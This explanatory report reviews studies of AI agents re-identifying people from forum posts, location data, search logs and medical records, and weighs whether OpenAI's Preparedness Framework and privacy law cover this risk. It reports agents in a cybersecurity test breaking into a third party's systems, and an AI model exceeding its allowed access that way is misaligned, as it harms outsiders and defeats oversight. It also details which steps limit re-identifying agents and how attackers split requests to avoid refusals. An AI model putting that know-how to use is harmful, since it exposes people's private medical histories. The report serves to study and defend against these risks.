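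The full system's recall falls fairly slowly as the gallery grows. At 90% precision, it fell from 68% among 1,000 Hacker News users to 55% among 89,000, and the researchers project about 45% among a million. Attribution by writing style gets worse much faster in Rocher and colleagues' data, so what people write about may identify them more reliably than their style does.

These results assume that the target is somewhere in the gallery. In another test with Reddit histories, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, the system would find about 9% of the people who had one, at 90% precision. That estimate deserves little weight because it requires a false-match rate of about one in a million among people who are not in the gallery, and the researchers tested only 5,000 such people. If the true rate were one in 5,000, precision would fall to about 4%,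 and a test of that size could easily miss the problem.

### Where the agents get stuck

Wen and Li designed their main experiment to show which part of identifying someone limits an agent. They used a language model to write 822 fictional interviews based on real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. They knew who each interview was about, so they could check every answer. They tested 15 combinations of models and settings, and the best five each named the right person in 47–48% of the interviews.

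The agents' main obstacle was search. When the right person appeared in the search results, the agents named them 91% of the time. But even the most successful agent's searches turned up the right person for only 53% of the interviews.

With web search switched off, three models that anyone can download still named 15–28% of the people, apparently from what they had learned in training. This probably matters less for patients, since few are well known enough for a model to have learned about them.

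The agents' confidence ratings were often a good guide to which names were correct. For six of the combinations, 18–45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89–97% of those the model had marked as high confidence. An intruder could use these ratings to decide which names to trust, at least with people as easy to find as these.

Ordinary de-identification gave limited protection. Wen and Li took 143 interviews that at least one agent had solved and used a standard tool to mask the names of people, places and organisations. The average success rate fell from 75% to 62%. Much of the identifying information was in everyday descriptions that the tool was not designed to remove. Replacing identifying details with false ones lowered the success rate to 34%, but some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and disregarded them.

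### Names from location data

Agents can also work from clues other than text. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) tested whether agents could name people from the kind of phone location data that commercial brokers sell. The researchers recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland who consented to the attempt. To avoid using anyone's real movements, they generated three weeks of artificial location points around each volunteer's true home and workplace. The agents worked out the two addresses, searched public sources for a matching name, and looked for independent confirmation, stopping if the evidence was too weak.

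The agents named 19 people, 18 of them correctly. Thees and colleagues report this as 18 of all 43 volunteers (42%) and as 18 of the 25 (72%) they judged identifiable after searching the web for each volunteer themselves. For two of the others, public information led only to the right household. For the remaining 16, it was not enough to identify even the household.

The 72% is the better measure of the agents' skill, because it leaves out people whom nobody could have found. The 42% also depends on how visible the volunteers are online, and is closer to what an intruder could expect from a similar group. Neither figure is very precise with so few people. The count of 25 identifiable people depends on how well the researchers searched, and a more thorough search might have found more.

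The agents failed to name seven identifiable people. For two of them, the agents had the right name among the candidates but considered the evidence too weak. For another two, they found the right household and therefore at least the surname. A less cautious intruder could have used these results.

Each attempt ran unattended for about 17 minutes and cost $2.24, or about $5.35 per correct name. The researchers expect that a person would take longer, but they did not time anyone. They compare their 72% with a 2007 study by Krumm, which named about 5% of 172 drivers. The two results are hard to compare because Krumm counted every driver, used real GPS data and often failed to locate the right home, whereas the artificial points in the Swiss experiment clustered around the true address. The volunteers were also fairly visible online, since 33 of the 43 were named on a company website.

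### Small fragments of data

The success rate was far lower in a large test on real search records. EU law requires Google to share search data with competitors, and the European Commission has specified how to anonymise it. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by Google's parent company, Alphabet, used language models to look for named people in this data. Most of the targets were speakers, authors or participants at public events. The team built profiles of them from public sources and looked for searches that matched them.

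The team proposed matches for 1,972 of the 98,501 targets, and Google confirmed 93, a recall of 0.094%. Of the matches Google could check, 5.7% were right. Counting every match it couldn't check as correct would raise the recall to 0.87%.

The team also started from unusual searches and looked for the person behind them. They investigated 24 small groups of searches and found two suspected matches, too few to send to Google under the study's rules.

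The results differ from Lermen's partly because the search data gives less information about each person. A Hacker News profile may summarise years of posts, while the search data is split into sessions of at most three records, with nothing to show which sessions belong to the same user. The team also had to analyse the data on a locked-down system without internet access, which made the task harder.

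Each confirmed match took about three hours of human labour, or €105, not counting the cost of the models or of Google's checks. That is much less than the 24 hours per unconfirmed match in the eye-drop trial, though the data and the targets were very different. Reviewing the proposed matches by hand roughly doubled their precision, from 5.2% to 11.3%. Skipping the review let the team try more people and find more of them, but it also produced many more wrong names. An intruder without Google's help could not tell which names were right.

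### From online profiles to patient records

No published study appears to have tested a web-searching agent on real patient records, published case reports or patient forums. Conclusions about medical data therefore have to be inferred step by step from the evidence on online profiles.

Extracting clues carries over best to medical records. Jiang and colleagues showed that even a small model can infer facts about a patient from a de-identified note. In *Evaluating LLMs' Potential to Identify Rare Patient Identifiers in Patient Health Records*, Falis, Gruber and colleagues found that a language model can pick out rare details that might identify someone, although many of the details it flagged posed no real risk.

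A few such details can quickly narrow the candidates. In *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated doctors describing patients to a chatbot one detail at a time, without any of the identifiers on the Safe Harbor list. They used 133,262 artificial patients. After at most 11 details, such as age by decade, main diagnosis and main medication, 80% of the sampled patients were in a group of fewer than five with the same details, and 65% were unique.

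The closest test on real records is in *PrivMeSA* (2026), a study of a medical AI system that shares information about a patient with outside models. A language model playing the attacker reads the shared messages, extracts details such as vital signs and the reason for the visit, and looks them up in a registry of 425,087 emergency visits. A patient counts as re-identifiable if ten or fewer people match those details. The registry is de-identified, so the test cannot produce a name.

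In both studies, the researchers supplied the reference database. Without one, an agent has to find the patient on the web, which was the hardest step even for people with public profiles. An agent could find the interviewed scientists because they had described the same work in public, but most patients don't publish their blood test results.

Hospitals also remove many of the details that make a web search useful. The released records in MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital collection, contain no names and no places smaller than a state, according to *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026). Each patient's dates are shifted by a random amount, so an agent couldn't use them to look for a news story from the right week. Unusual combinations of diseases remain and could still narrow the search.

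An agent could take over different parts of the medical experiments described earlier.

| Experiment | What an agent could do | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Matching head MRI scans to photographs | Run the software and rule out results of the wrong age, sex or region | A scan with a usable face, and named photographs to search |
| Matching X-rays or retinal images | Run the matching model and compare the published details | A named image or report from the same patient |
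| Tracing a genome through relatives | Help build the family tree from public sources | A relative's DNA in a database it can search |
| Identifying patients from clinical notes | Extract clues, look for people who fit and compare them | A patient database, or public information that overlaps with the note |

The last column contains mostly data that an agent can't produce by reasoning. If an intruder already has that data, an agent could help a lot. In the NYU experiment, for example, it could check each candidate against the whole note instead of picking one at random, for perhaps a few dollars per person. Nobody has measured how much that would raise the 0.34% success rate.

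Patients whose illness or accident made the news are also at more risk, because an agent could collect news reports much faster than a person could. Confirming the matches would still be difficult. Sweeney used news reports to match 35 patients to Washington State hospital records, but Branson and colleagues list only eight of those matches as verified.

UK guidance now requires testers running trial re-identification attacks to consider intruders who use language models, not only those who work by hand, according to *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026).

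The results from online profiles apply most directly to patient forums, where people may write about their illness under a pseudonym for years. They often also mention their work, family and town, and no hospital removes those details. In one of their Reddit tests, Lermen and colleagues told the model to treat posting in a diabetes or depression forum as a clue to the user's identity.

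## Whether re-identification meets OpenAI's tests for a tracked capability

Several AI developers test whether each new model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, and they strengthen their safeguards if it could. OpenAI has published its criteria for choosing which abilities to test this way, so we can check whether re-identification would qualify.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability qualifies as a tracked category only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI measures each tracked category in every major new model and sets thresholds that trigger safeguards. It currently tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

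The April 2025 text of OpenAI's framework is the right one to apply here, because OpenAI used its threshold for cyberattacks almost word for word when it assessed the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI had announced in August that it would develop the framework further. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify its training safeguards.

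### What tracking involves

Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before release. A model reaches Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new route to severe harm with no real precedent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

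GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

The rating led to expensive safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company began monitoring all use of Astra with tools in early August, when it suspected the model might be at this level. Automated detectors flag suspicious activity, and staff are expected to pause it if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The company also encrypted stored copies of Astra and trained it to refuse more harmful requests. In tests of attempts to trick the models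 into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

Besides the rating, another reason for these measures was what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into a third party's systems. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards.

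OpenAI's response was also milder than its 2025 text suggests. If a model reaches the Critical level, that text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the new version, objected that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. OpenAI later held back its largest training run until 28 August but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

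OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to get in the way of some legitimate security work. If OpenAI tracked re-identification, the safeguards would probably include similar refusals, monitoring and limits on access. These would also affect people with good reasons to match records to names, such as a hospital auditing its own notes or a genealogist tracing a family.

### Plausible

OpenAI considers a risk plausible if it can identify "a causal pathway for a severe harm" that frontier AI enables. For re-identification, someone who has already downloaded de-identified health records could run an agent on thousands of them, keep the names the agent rates as most likely to be correct, and blackmail the patients or publish the list.

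AI can already do parts of re-identification. Agents have named between a quarter and two thirds of the forum users they tried to identify, and some models' confidence ratings are a good guide to which names are right. Even small models can infer facts about a patient from a de-identified note.

The evidence is weakest for the step from a patient's record to a name, which nobody appears to have tested with a web-searching agent. Jwa and colleagues also knew of no real-world attack on brain imaging data.

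A lack of known attacks would not rule out tracking re-identification. OpenAI accepts that new risks may call for safeguards against harms that have never happened, and it tracks the risk of biological weapons without requiring evidence that a chatbot has helped someone build one. An agent could plausibly identify some patients, but whether that could lead to harm on the scale OpenAI has in mind depends on the severity criterion.

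### Measurable

A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Re-identification fits this criterion well because testers can check whether a proposed name is correct, as Wen and Li did with fictional interviews and Thees and colleagues did with consenting volunteers. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* calls for protocols to evaluate this kind of linkage and safeguards against it.

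Re-identification tests resemble the real misuse more closely than OpenAI's biological tests do, because a tester can ask an agent to identify a consenting volunteer and observe the whole attempt. OpenAI can't ask a model to make a pathogen and see whether it works, so it uses substitutes. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments.

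Estimating harm from a test score is hard, because a model that identifies half of a group of programmers with public profiles may identify almost no patients. A useful test would need records like those hospitals release, about people with an ordinary online presence.

Refusals also complicate the measurement. OpenAI wants to test what a determined attacker could get out of a model, so it uses versions that almost never refuse the test questions for safety reasons. Sometimes it instead uses the normal model and counts each refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper limit on the model's ability. On one set of 60 laboratory questions, this adjustment raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, moving it past the 80% threshold.

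Counting every refusal as a success could make a cautious model look far more capable at re-identification than it is, because even agents that did not refuse failed to name the right person in more than half of Wen and Li's interviews. It would be better to test a version trained not to refuse, as OpenAI does for its most sensitive biological tests. With that change, re-identification meets the measurability criterion at least as well as some of the abilities OpenAI already tracks.

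### Severe

OpenAI defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. To count as a tracked capability, re-identification would have to be able to cause harm on that scale.

Suppose, for illustration, that each person whose diagnosis becomes public loses $10,000 through a lost job, higher insurance costs or blackmail. MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital collection, covers 50,920 patients. If an intruder identified all of them, their losses would total about $500 million. Losses would reach $200 billion only if 20 million people were identified, which is every patient in nearly 400 collections of that size.

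The cost of running the agents would not prevent an intruder from naming 20 million patients. At the Hacker News rate of about $1.50 to $6 per correct name, the total would be $30 million to $120 million. The intruder would have more trouble finding 20 million sensitive records with enough information to identify the patients.

The number of deaths and grave injuries would depend on who was exposed. A list of people treated for HIV or for complications of an illegal abortion could lead to arrests or violence in some countries. This seems to me the best argument that re-identification could meet the criterion, because a few thousand names might be enough. But a government could often get such a list without AI by ordering hospitals to hand over named records. The argument is more convincing for armed groups and extortionists, who can't give such orders. Nobody has estimated how often any of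 this would happen.

Another argument for tracking re-identification comes from OpenAI's cybersecurity category, where a model can reach High by removing bottlenecks and so increasing the volume of existing kinds of cyberattack. An agent that identifies people cheaply similarly increases the volume of privacy violations. But cyberattacks can shut down a hospital or a power grid, and the damage can spread to everyone who depends on it. Identifying one patient doesn't usually expose others, except when the data also concerns relatives, as a genome does.

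OpenAI's treatment of persuasion suggests that it would not accept the argument from volume. An influence campaign, like mass re-identification, may do a little harm to each of a very large number of people. Persuasion was a tracked category until 2025, when OpenAI removed it because its risks did not fit the new criteria. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would instead handle persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the new framework, with some praising its clearer risk categories.

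On present evidence, re-identification does not meet OpenAI's severe-harm criterion. OpenAI says it sets this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. This division is reasonable, but it means a model could help expose a million people's medical histories without OpenAI necessarily counting that as a severe harm.

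### Net new

A harm is net new if nobody could cause it using existing tools other than frontier AI, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". OpenAI gives tools available in 2021 as an example of existing tools. A harm that was already possible can therefore count as net new if AI makes it much cheaper to cause or enables many more people to cause it.

Existing tools already work well for identifying people from head scans and photographs. The Mayo Clinic team used a commercial face recognition service, and the Giessen team used a free face search service that took minutes per person. Neither team used a frontier model. An AI agent could run the same software and discard results of the wrong age or sex, but it would save little time because the task is already short.

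A fair test of uplift would give two groups of people the same rendered faces and the same face search service, and give one group an AI agent as well. If both groups identified about the same number of faces, the agent would have added little, even if it did well when tested alone.

After 2021, Microsoft restricted its face recognition services, which leaves many intruders with less accurate free programs. A general AI model that matched faces as well as the Microsoft service would undo that protection, but oddly, it would offer nothing new under the 2021 baseline, because the Microsoft service was already available then.

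Much of the re-identification from other medical data also relies on specialist software. Researchers matched chest X-rays and retinal photographs with purpose-built networks, and the NYU team needed only a very small language model for clinical notes. An intruder with the right hospital data would not need a frontier model to repeat these attacks.

Frontier AI helps most with re-identification that requires reading scattered clues, searching the web and judging whether a candidate fits. Lermen and colleagues say their agents did in minutes work that could take an investigator hours. Staab and colleagues, cited by Thees and colleagues, found that language models inferred personal attributes from text about 240 times faster than human investigators and at about one hundredth of the cost.

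Investigators in the eye-drop trial spent 24.2 hours on each suspected match, which would cost about €850 at the €35 hourly labour rate from the study of search data. Lermen's agents cost $1 to $4 per attempt. The people and data were too different for an exact ratio, but an intruder who could once afford to investigate a handful of people may now be able to try thousands.

There is therefore a good case for counting re-identification from text, but not face matching, as net new in cost and scale. The case for text is still incomplete because the criterion concerns severe harm, and cheap searches have not yet produced correct names from patient records.

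### Instantaneous or irremediable

A risk meets the last criterion if its severe harms are either felt immediately or "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

A disclosed diagnosis can't be withdrawn. A medical history can't be replaced like a stolen card number, and an employer who has read it can't be made to forget it. Genetic data is even harder to contain because it also reveals information about relatives, including children not yet born. A better model may also identify patients years after a hospital released their data.

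If an intruder has put a name to a record but not yet told anyone, the police or the AI company might be able to limit the damage by stopping them. Large-scale re-identification also takes time, which gives a hospital some chance to notice misuse of data it still controls. After disclosure, a court can order a website to remove the information or an employer to pay compensation.

These measures reduce some of the consequences but don't make the information private again. False matches can also do lasting damage, since a person wrongly linked to a psychiatric record may have to reveal their real medical history to disprove it. I think the harm to the people affected is irremediable in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI's definition also requires it to be severe.

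Under OpenAI's current criteria, severity is the main obstacle to making re-identification a tracked category. Better evidence that agents can identify patients would strengthen the case on plausibility and cost, but the harm would still have to reach the number of deaths or amount of damage OpenAI requires.

### What other frameworks and laws cover

OpenAI uses a lower threshold for harm in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. The framework explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

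| OpenAI document | Main risks covered | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Frontier Governance Framework | Cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control of AI | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident |

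Neither document lists privacy or re-identification as a category. The lower threshold would be easier to reach, since at the invented figure of $10,000 per person, identifying 100,000 people would cause $1 billion in harm. But a lost job or public humiliation may not count as a property loss, and identifications by many unconnected intruders over several years would not be a single incident.

Legal requirements can lead a company to cover a risk it has left out of its own framework, as happened with manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025, but the document it wrote a year later to comply with the law includes harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Privacy could be added in the same way if regulators asked for it. The EU's AI Act defines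 systemic risk broadly enough to include serious effects on fundamental rights, which in EU law include the protection of personal data.

Other developers have similar systems. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing organisation METR, lists nine developers that set capability thresholds, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It notes that NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks emphasise risks in particular domains and do not focus only on catastrophes. Medical privacy would fit more naturally in a framework of that kind than in one designed around mass casualties.

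A new risk can also go unlisted because nobody looked for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI 0% on open-ended testing for unknown risks, because the company's framework describes no procedure for discovering new kinds of risk before release. OpenAI says it consults outside researchers and periodically reviews its categories, but the framework does not commit it to testing that might reveal an unexpected ability to identify people.

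### Ways to test without full tracking

Full tracking would bring the strongest safeguards, but OpenAI would have to relax its definition of severe harm or find a convincing way that re-identification could lead to mass casualties. If it relaxed the definition for privacy, it would struggle to explain why fraud, harassment and persuasion should stay off the list of tracked capabilities.

The framework also has research categories for abilities that don't meet all five criteria but could "cause or contribute to severe harm". OpenAI promises to study how these abilities might cause harm, develop better tests and publish summaries where feasible. Nuclear and radiological capabilities are in this group partly because they can't be fully studied outside a classified setting. Re-identification, by contrast, is fairly easy to test, but it is unclear how much harm would follow. Research status would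 suit it if OpenAI took the threat from armed groups or extortionists seriously. The company would then study the risk without having to add safeguards before every release.

OpenAI could also include re-identification in its routine safety tests. The system card for Astra reports tests on difficult conversations drawn from real use, and tests of whether the model refuses legitimate requests. Adding requests to identify patients would take little effort. However, these tests measure whether a model is willing to help, not whether it is able to, and Lermen and colleagues note that an attacker can split the work into ordinary tasks that are hard to recognise as misuse.

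Wen and Li argue that evaluations of defences for agents with web search should examine what the agent retrieves and pieces together, as well as its answer. Otherwise an agent that finds a person's name but leaves it out of the answer would look harmless. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* calls for evaluation protocols, which would require less of a developer than a tracked category, since a developer can measure an ability without committing to particular safeguards at particular scores.

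An outside organisation could measure this capability and compare many developers' models on the same records. It could include models that anyone can download, which no single company's framework covers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot for which the company invited four organisations to work inside it. The pilot covers the behaviour of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring, but a similar arrangement could give testers secure access to a version of a model that doesn't refuse requests.

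I think outside measurement combined with routine testing of each new model fits the evidence best. It would answer the question about patient records that existing experiments leave open, and nobody would first have to decide whether exposed diagnoses belong in the same category as biological weapons. A bad result would not force a developer to act, but agreeing on a threshold in advance would help with that.

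### A threshold based on uplift

A threshold could compare how many people a tester identifies per dollar with and without the model. The count should include only names that meet a high standard of precision, because an intruder who can't check the names has little use for a list full of wrong ones. With precision fixed at 99%, the comparison is

yield = number of right names / total cost in dollars

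uplift = yield with the model / yield with existing tools

The total cost includes failed attempts, search fees and people's time. The following invented test uses 1,000 volunteers and their de-identified records.

| Method | Right names | Recall | Total cost | Cost per right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators with a search engine and face search | 20 | 2% | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Investigators with the same tools and an AI agent | 100 | 10% | $5,000 | $50 |

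The uplift is 100. A developer might decide, for example, to add safeguards when uplift exceeds 10 and recall exceeds 5%.

The recall requirement matters because the ratio alone can mislead. In Lermen's main test, the older method found only one person at 99% precision, so one more lucky match would have halved the ratio. A model could also have a very high ratio while finding very few people itself, if the older tools found almost nobody.

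To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of an agent's names are right, a test would need about 300 names without a single mistake. At 10% recall, that would take roughly 3,000 volunteers. The 19 names in the experiment by Thees and colleagues are far too few to show 99% precision. Showing 90% precision takes only 29 names without a mistake, so testers could use volunteers for that and fictional records for the 99% standard. The fictional test would have to check that the model had not simply remembered the people involved.

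Testers would also have to include people whom nobody can find, because an agent that always names someone will be wrong about them. They would need to set a separate confidence cut-off for each model. In Wen and Li's experiment, names that Gemini 3.1 Pro rated as high confidence were right only 44% of the time, while those rated very high were right 97% of the time. For some other models, the two ratings were almost equally reliable.

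A model's uplift can depend heavily on which existing tools it is compared with. Two of the five best performers in Wen and Li's test, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, are models that anyone can download. A new commercial model with similar results would have a large uplift over the tools of 2021 but almost none over those two models. A hospital deciding whether to publish records needs the 2021 baseline, because it shows whether AI has made patients easier to identify. The current baseline shows whether restricting one more model would protect those patients. OpenAI allows for this difference in its framework, under which it may relax its safeguards if another developer has already released a comparably dangerous model without them, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

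## What privacy law already requires of those who hold the data

Hospitals and researchers already have a legal duty to judge whether the records they share could identify anyone. On one view, the duty should stay with them, and AI developers don't need to test for re-identification. A hospital knows what its records contain and who is asking for them, and it can choose between publishing them and keeping them under its control. An AI company doesn't know these things, and it can't protect the records from an intruder who uses a competitor's model or a free face recognition program.

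The hospital may not be able to judge the risk well. Jwa and colleagues call assessing even one brain imaging dataset daunting, because it takes both technical and legal knowledge. They note that institutions mostly leave the assessment to the researchers who want to share the data. These researchers get limited help from the law, since lawyers in both the US and the EU still disagree about what counts as identifiable.

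### Head scans as "comparable images"

To use HIPAA's Safe Harbor checklist, a hospital must remove "full-face photographs and any comparable images". HIPAA doesn't define "comparable". According to *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, the Mayo Clinic team asked whether a brain MRI, PET or CT scan counts, but the workshop did not settle the question.

On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only pictures of faces. That would exclude an MRI file, which contains measurements of tissue and shows a face only after software draws one. On a broad reading, it covers any image that software can match to a person. That seems to go too far, because it would include chest X-rays, and hardly anyone outside a hospital has a named X-ray to compare them with.

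A more sensible reading is that an image is comparable to a photograph of a face if someone can match it to one. Microsoft's software matched nearly all intact structural MRI scans and most CT scans to photographs, so both would count as comparable. PET scans are harder to classify because the software matched less than half of them. The fast MRI scans used to measure brain activity would probably not count, since their match rate was 8% or less.

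Researchers have not always treated head scans as comparable to full-face photographs, which HIPAA counts as identifiers. Most US studies of ageing left the face in their scans, partly because researchers thought face recognition would rarely succeed. Some large repositories, such as OpenNeuro, now require scans to meet HIPAA's de-identification standards, and researchers usually remove the face to comply.

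The legal status of intact scans matters most for head and neck cancer, where defacing may remove the tumour. If an intact scan counts as comparable to a full-face photograph, a hospital can't share it under Safe Harbor, however low the risk of re-identification. The hospital would need an expert's determination, the patient's authorisation, or a waiver from a privacy or ethics board. Workshop participants suggested restricted access and data use agreements for scans that can't be defaced and still pose too much risk.

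Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining data could identify someone. According to the official guidance that Jwa and colleagues cite, reading a re-identification study does not give a hospital such knowledge, because it need not assume that every recipient can use the published methods. A hospital can therefore know that the Mayo team matched about 8% of scans to photographs, even after defacing the scans with the team's own program, and still meet this requirement.

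This keeps Safe Harbor simple, but it also means that better re-identification software hardly affects whether a hospital complies. It may even discourage hospitals from testing their own data. If a hospital audits its notes and finds that a program can identify particular patients, it knows something far more specific than it would from reading a paper, and it would have trouble arguing that it lacked actual knowledge.

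### Expert determination as software improves

Expert determination adapts more easily, because the expert has to consider whether anyone has a way to connect the data to a named source. Jwa and colleagues accept that a defaced scan may keep distinctive features and that named photographs are easy to find. They argue that such scans still meet the standard because face recognition does not reliably match them to the photographs. In their simulation, it found the right person at most 0.8% of the time in a realistic population.

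The argument is reasonable for a search of a whole city. It is weaker if the intruder knows that the target took part in a particular study, because the pool may then be about 100 people. It is also weaker if the intruder fills in the missing face. In a simulated population of 6,500, intruders who did this succeeded 8.6% of the time, and an expert would struggle to describe a risk of about one in twelve as "very small".

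An expert's conclusion can also go out of date. One speaker at the 2023 workshop estimated that face recognition had improved about twentyfold in five years. According to the health department's guidance, some experts issue certificates with an expiry date, based on how quickly they expect computing and outside data to change. After that date, an expert would have to review any further releases. Under the guidance, data already released does not lose its protection merely because the certificate has expired.

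Under the Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people in the US, researchers can study shared data without new consent or ethics review if they cannot "readily ascertain" who the participants are. Official guidance concentrates on who holds the key that links each participant's code to a name, but an intruder could identify someone without the key by matching a face or searching the web.

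Since 2018 the Common Rule has required federal agencies to re-examine what counts as identifiable at least every four years. AI changes faster than that; four years ago, nobody could pay a few dollars to have an AI agent try to identify a stranger.

### NIH rules on open and controlled access

Since January 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required the researchers it funds to plan how they will share their data. The policy's non-binding guidance recommends that researchers follow both the HIPAA and Common Rule standards, even where neither applies, and consider controlled access even for de-identified data. Under controlled access, a repository decides who may use the data and on what terms.

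According to Jwa and colleagues, the guidance allows researchers to share data openly if the participants explicitly agreed to it, or if the data is de-identified and the researchers' institution has found that re-identification is very unlikely. Reasons to restrict access include limits in the consent form, stigmatising information, data that cannot be adequately de-identified, and new technologies that increase the risk to privacy.

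Jwa and colleagues concluded in 2024 that face recognition did not yet justify restricting defaced scans on that last ground. The case for restricting clinical notes is stronger, because AI agents have recently improved mainly at working from text. But NIH's guidance doesn't state how large an increase in risk is enough or assign the review to a particular office. An ethics board is the obvious candidate, though Jwa and colleagues doubt that every board has the expertise.

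### The same data in different hands

In the EU, a record can be personal data for one organisation and not for another, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of the failed bank Banco Popular Español for comments on whether they should receive compensation. It then sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, pseudonymised with codes instead of names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees privacy in EU institutions, that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data.

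The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) explains that the comments in the case related to the people who wrote them, because an opinion is closely linked to the person who holds it. Whether the writers were identifiable depended on the circumstances. Pseudonymisation can sometimes prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, and the data is then not personal for that recipient.

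The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. Its duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, so the Court judged the duty from the SRB's position. The Court set aside the lower court's decision, which had favoured the SRB, and sent the case back.

The ruling applies to a regulation for EU institutions, but courts must interpret that regulation the same way as the GDPR, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *CJEU clarifies requirements and definition of pseudonymisation*. If a hospital sends coded head scans to a university and keeps the key, the scans may not be personal data for the university. They are still personal data for the hospital, which must tell patients where it sends the scans.

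A university can treat pseudonymised scans as non-personal data only if it has neither the key nor any other reasonably available means of identifying the patients, as datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* points out. If the scans still show faces, a public face search service might be such a means.

In 2024 Jwa and colleagues wrote that coded, defaced scans would at best count as pseudonymised under the GDPR, so repositories would have to treat them as fully personal data. After the CJEU's ruling, that is too strict for some recipients. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*, the court rejected the regulators' view that pseudonymised data is always personal.

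Baker Botts is more cautious and would treat data as non-personal only if nobody in the processing chain is reasonably likely to be able to identify people. Taken literally, this test would undo the ruling, because the chain includes the original holder, who has the key. But the university should at least consider who might receive the scans next. If it publishes them, anyone could receive them, including someone with a photograph of a colleague. The ruling therefore helps a hospital that shares data with a few vetted partners much more than one that publishes it.

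### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission tried to write this approach into the GDPR in November 2025, when it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposed definition, data would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person, even if another organisation could. The data would also not become personal merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the person. In the hospital example, the university would have had less reason to worry about who received the scans next.

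In February 2026, EU privacy regulators opposed the Digital Omnibus's proposed change to the definition of personal data. According to LexisNexis' *EDPB and EDPS publish joint opinion opposing Digital Omnibus personal data changes*, they argued that it would significantly narrow the definition and go beyond the Court's rulings. They also objected to letting the Commission decide what counts as personal data after pseudonymisation.

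The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, took the regulators' side. The Council's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), proposed keeping the current definition and asking the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents identification. The opinion would not directly bind hospitals or national regulators. Supporters of the Commission's plan were unhappy with this approach. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) repeats an earlier warning that regulators who had made the GDPR a "law of everything" would interpret any new exemptions just as narrowly.

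The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds an amendment on pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations with the European Parliament can't begin until Parliament has its own position. By early December, Parliament had paused its work because of a split in its largest group, the EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a page from the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv. For now, hospitals have to work with the existing definition as the Court interpreted it in *EDPS v SRB*.

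### When a new model changes the status of old data

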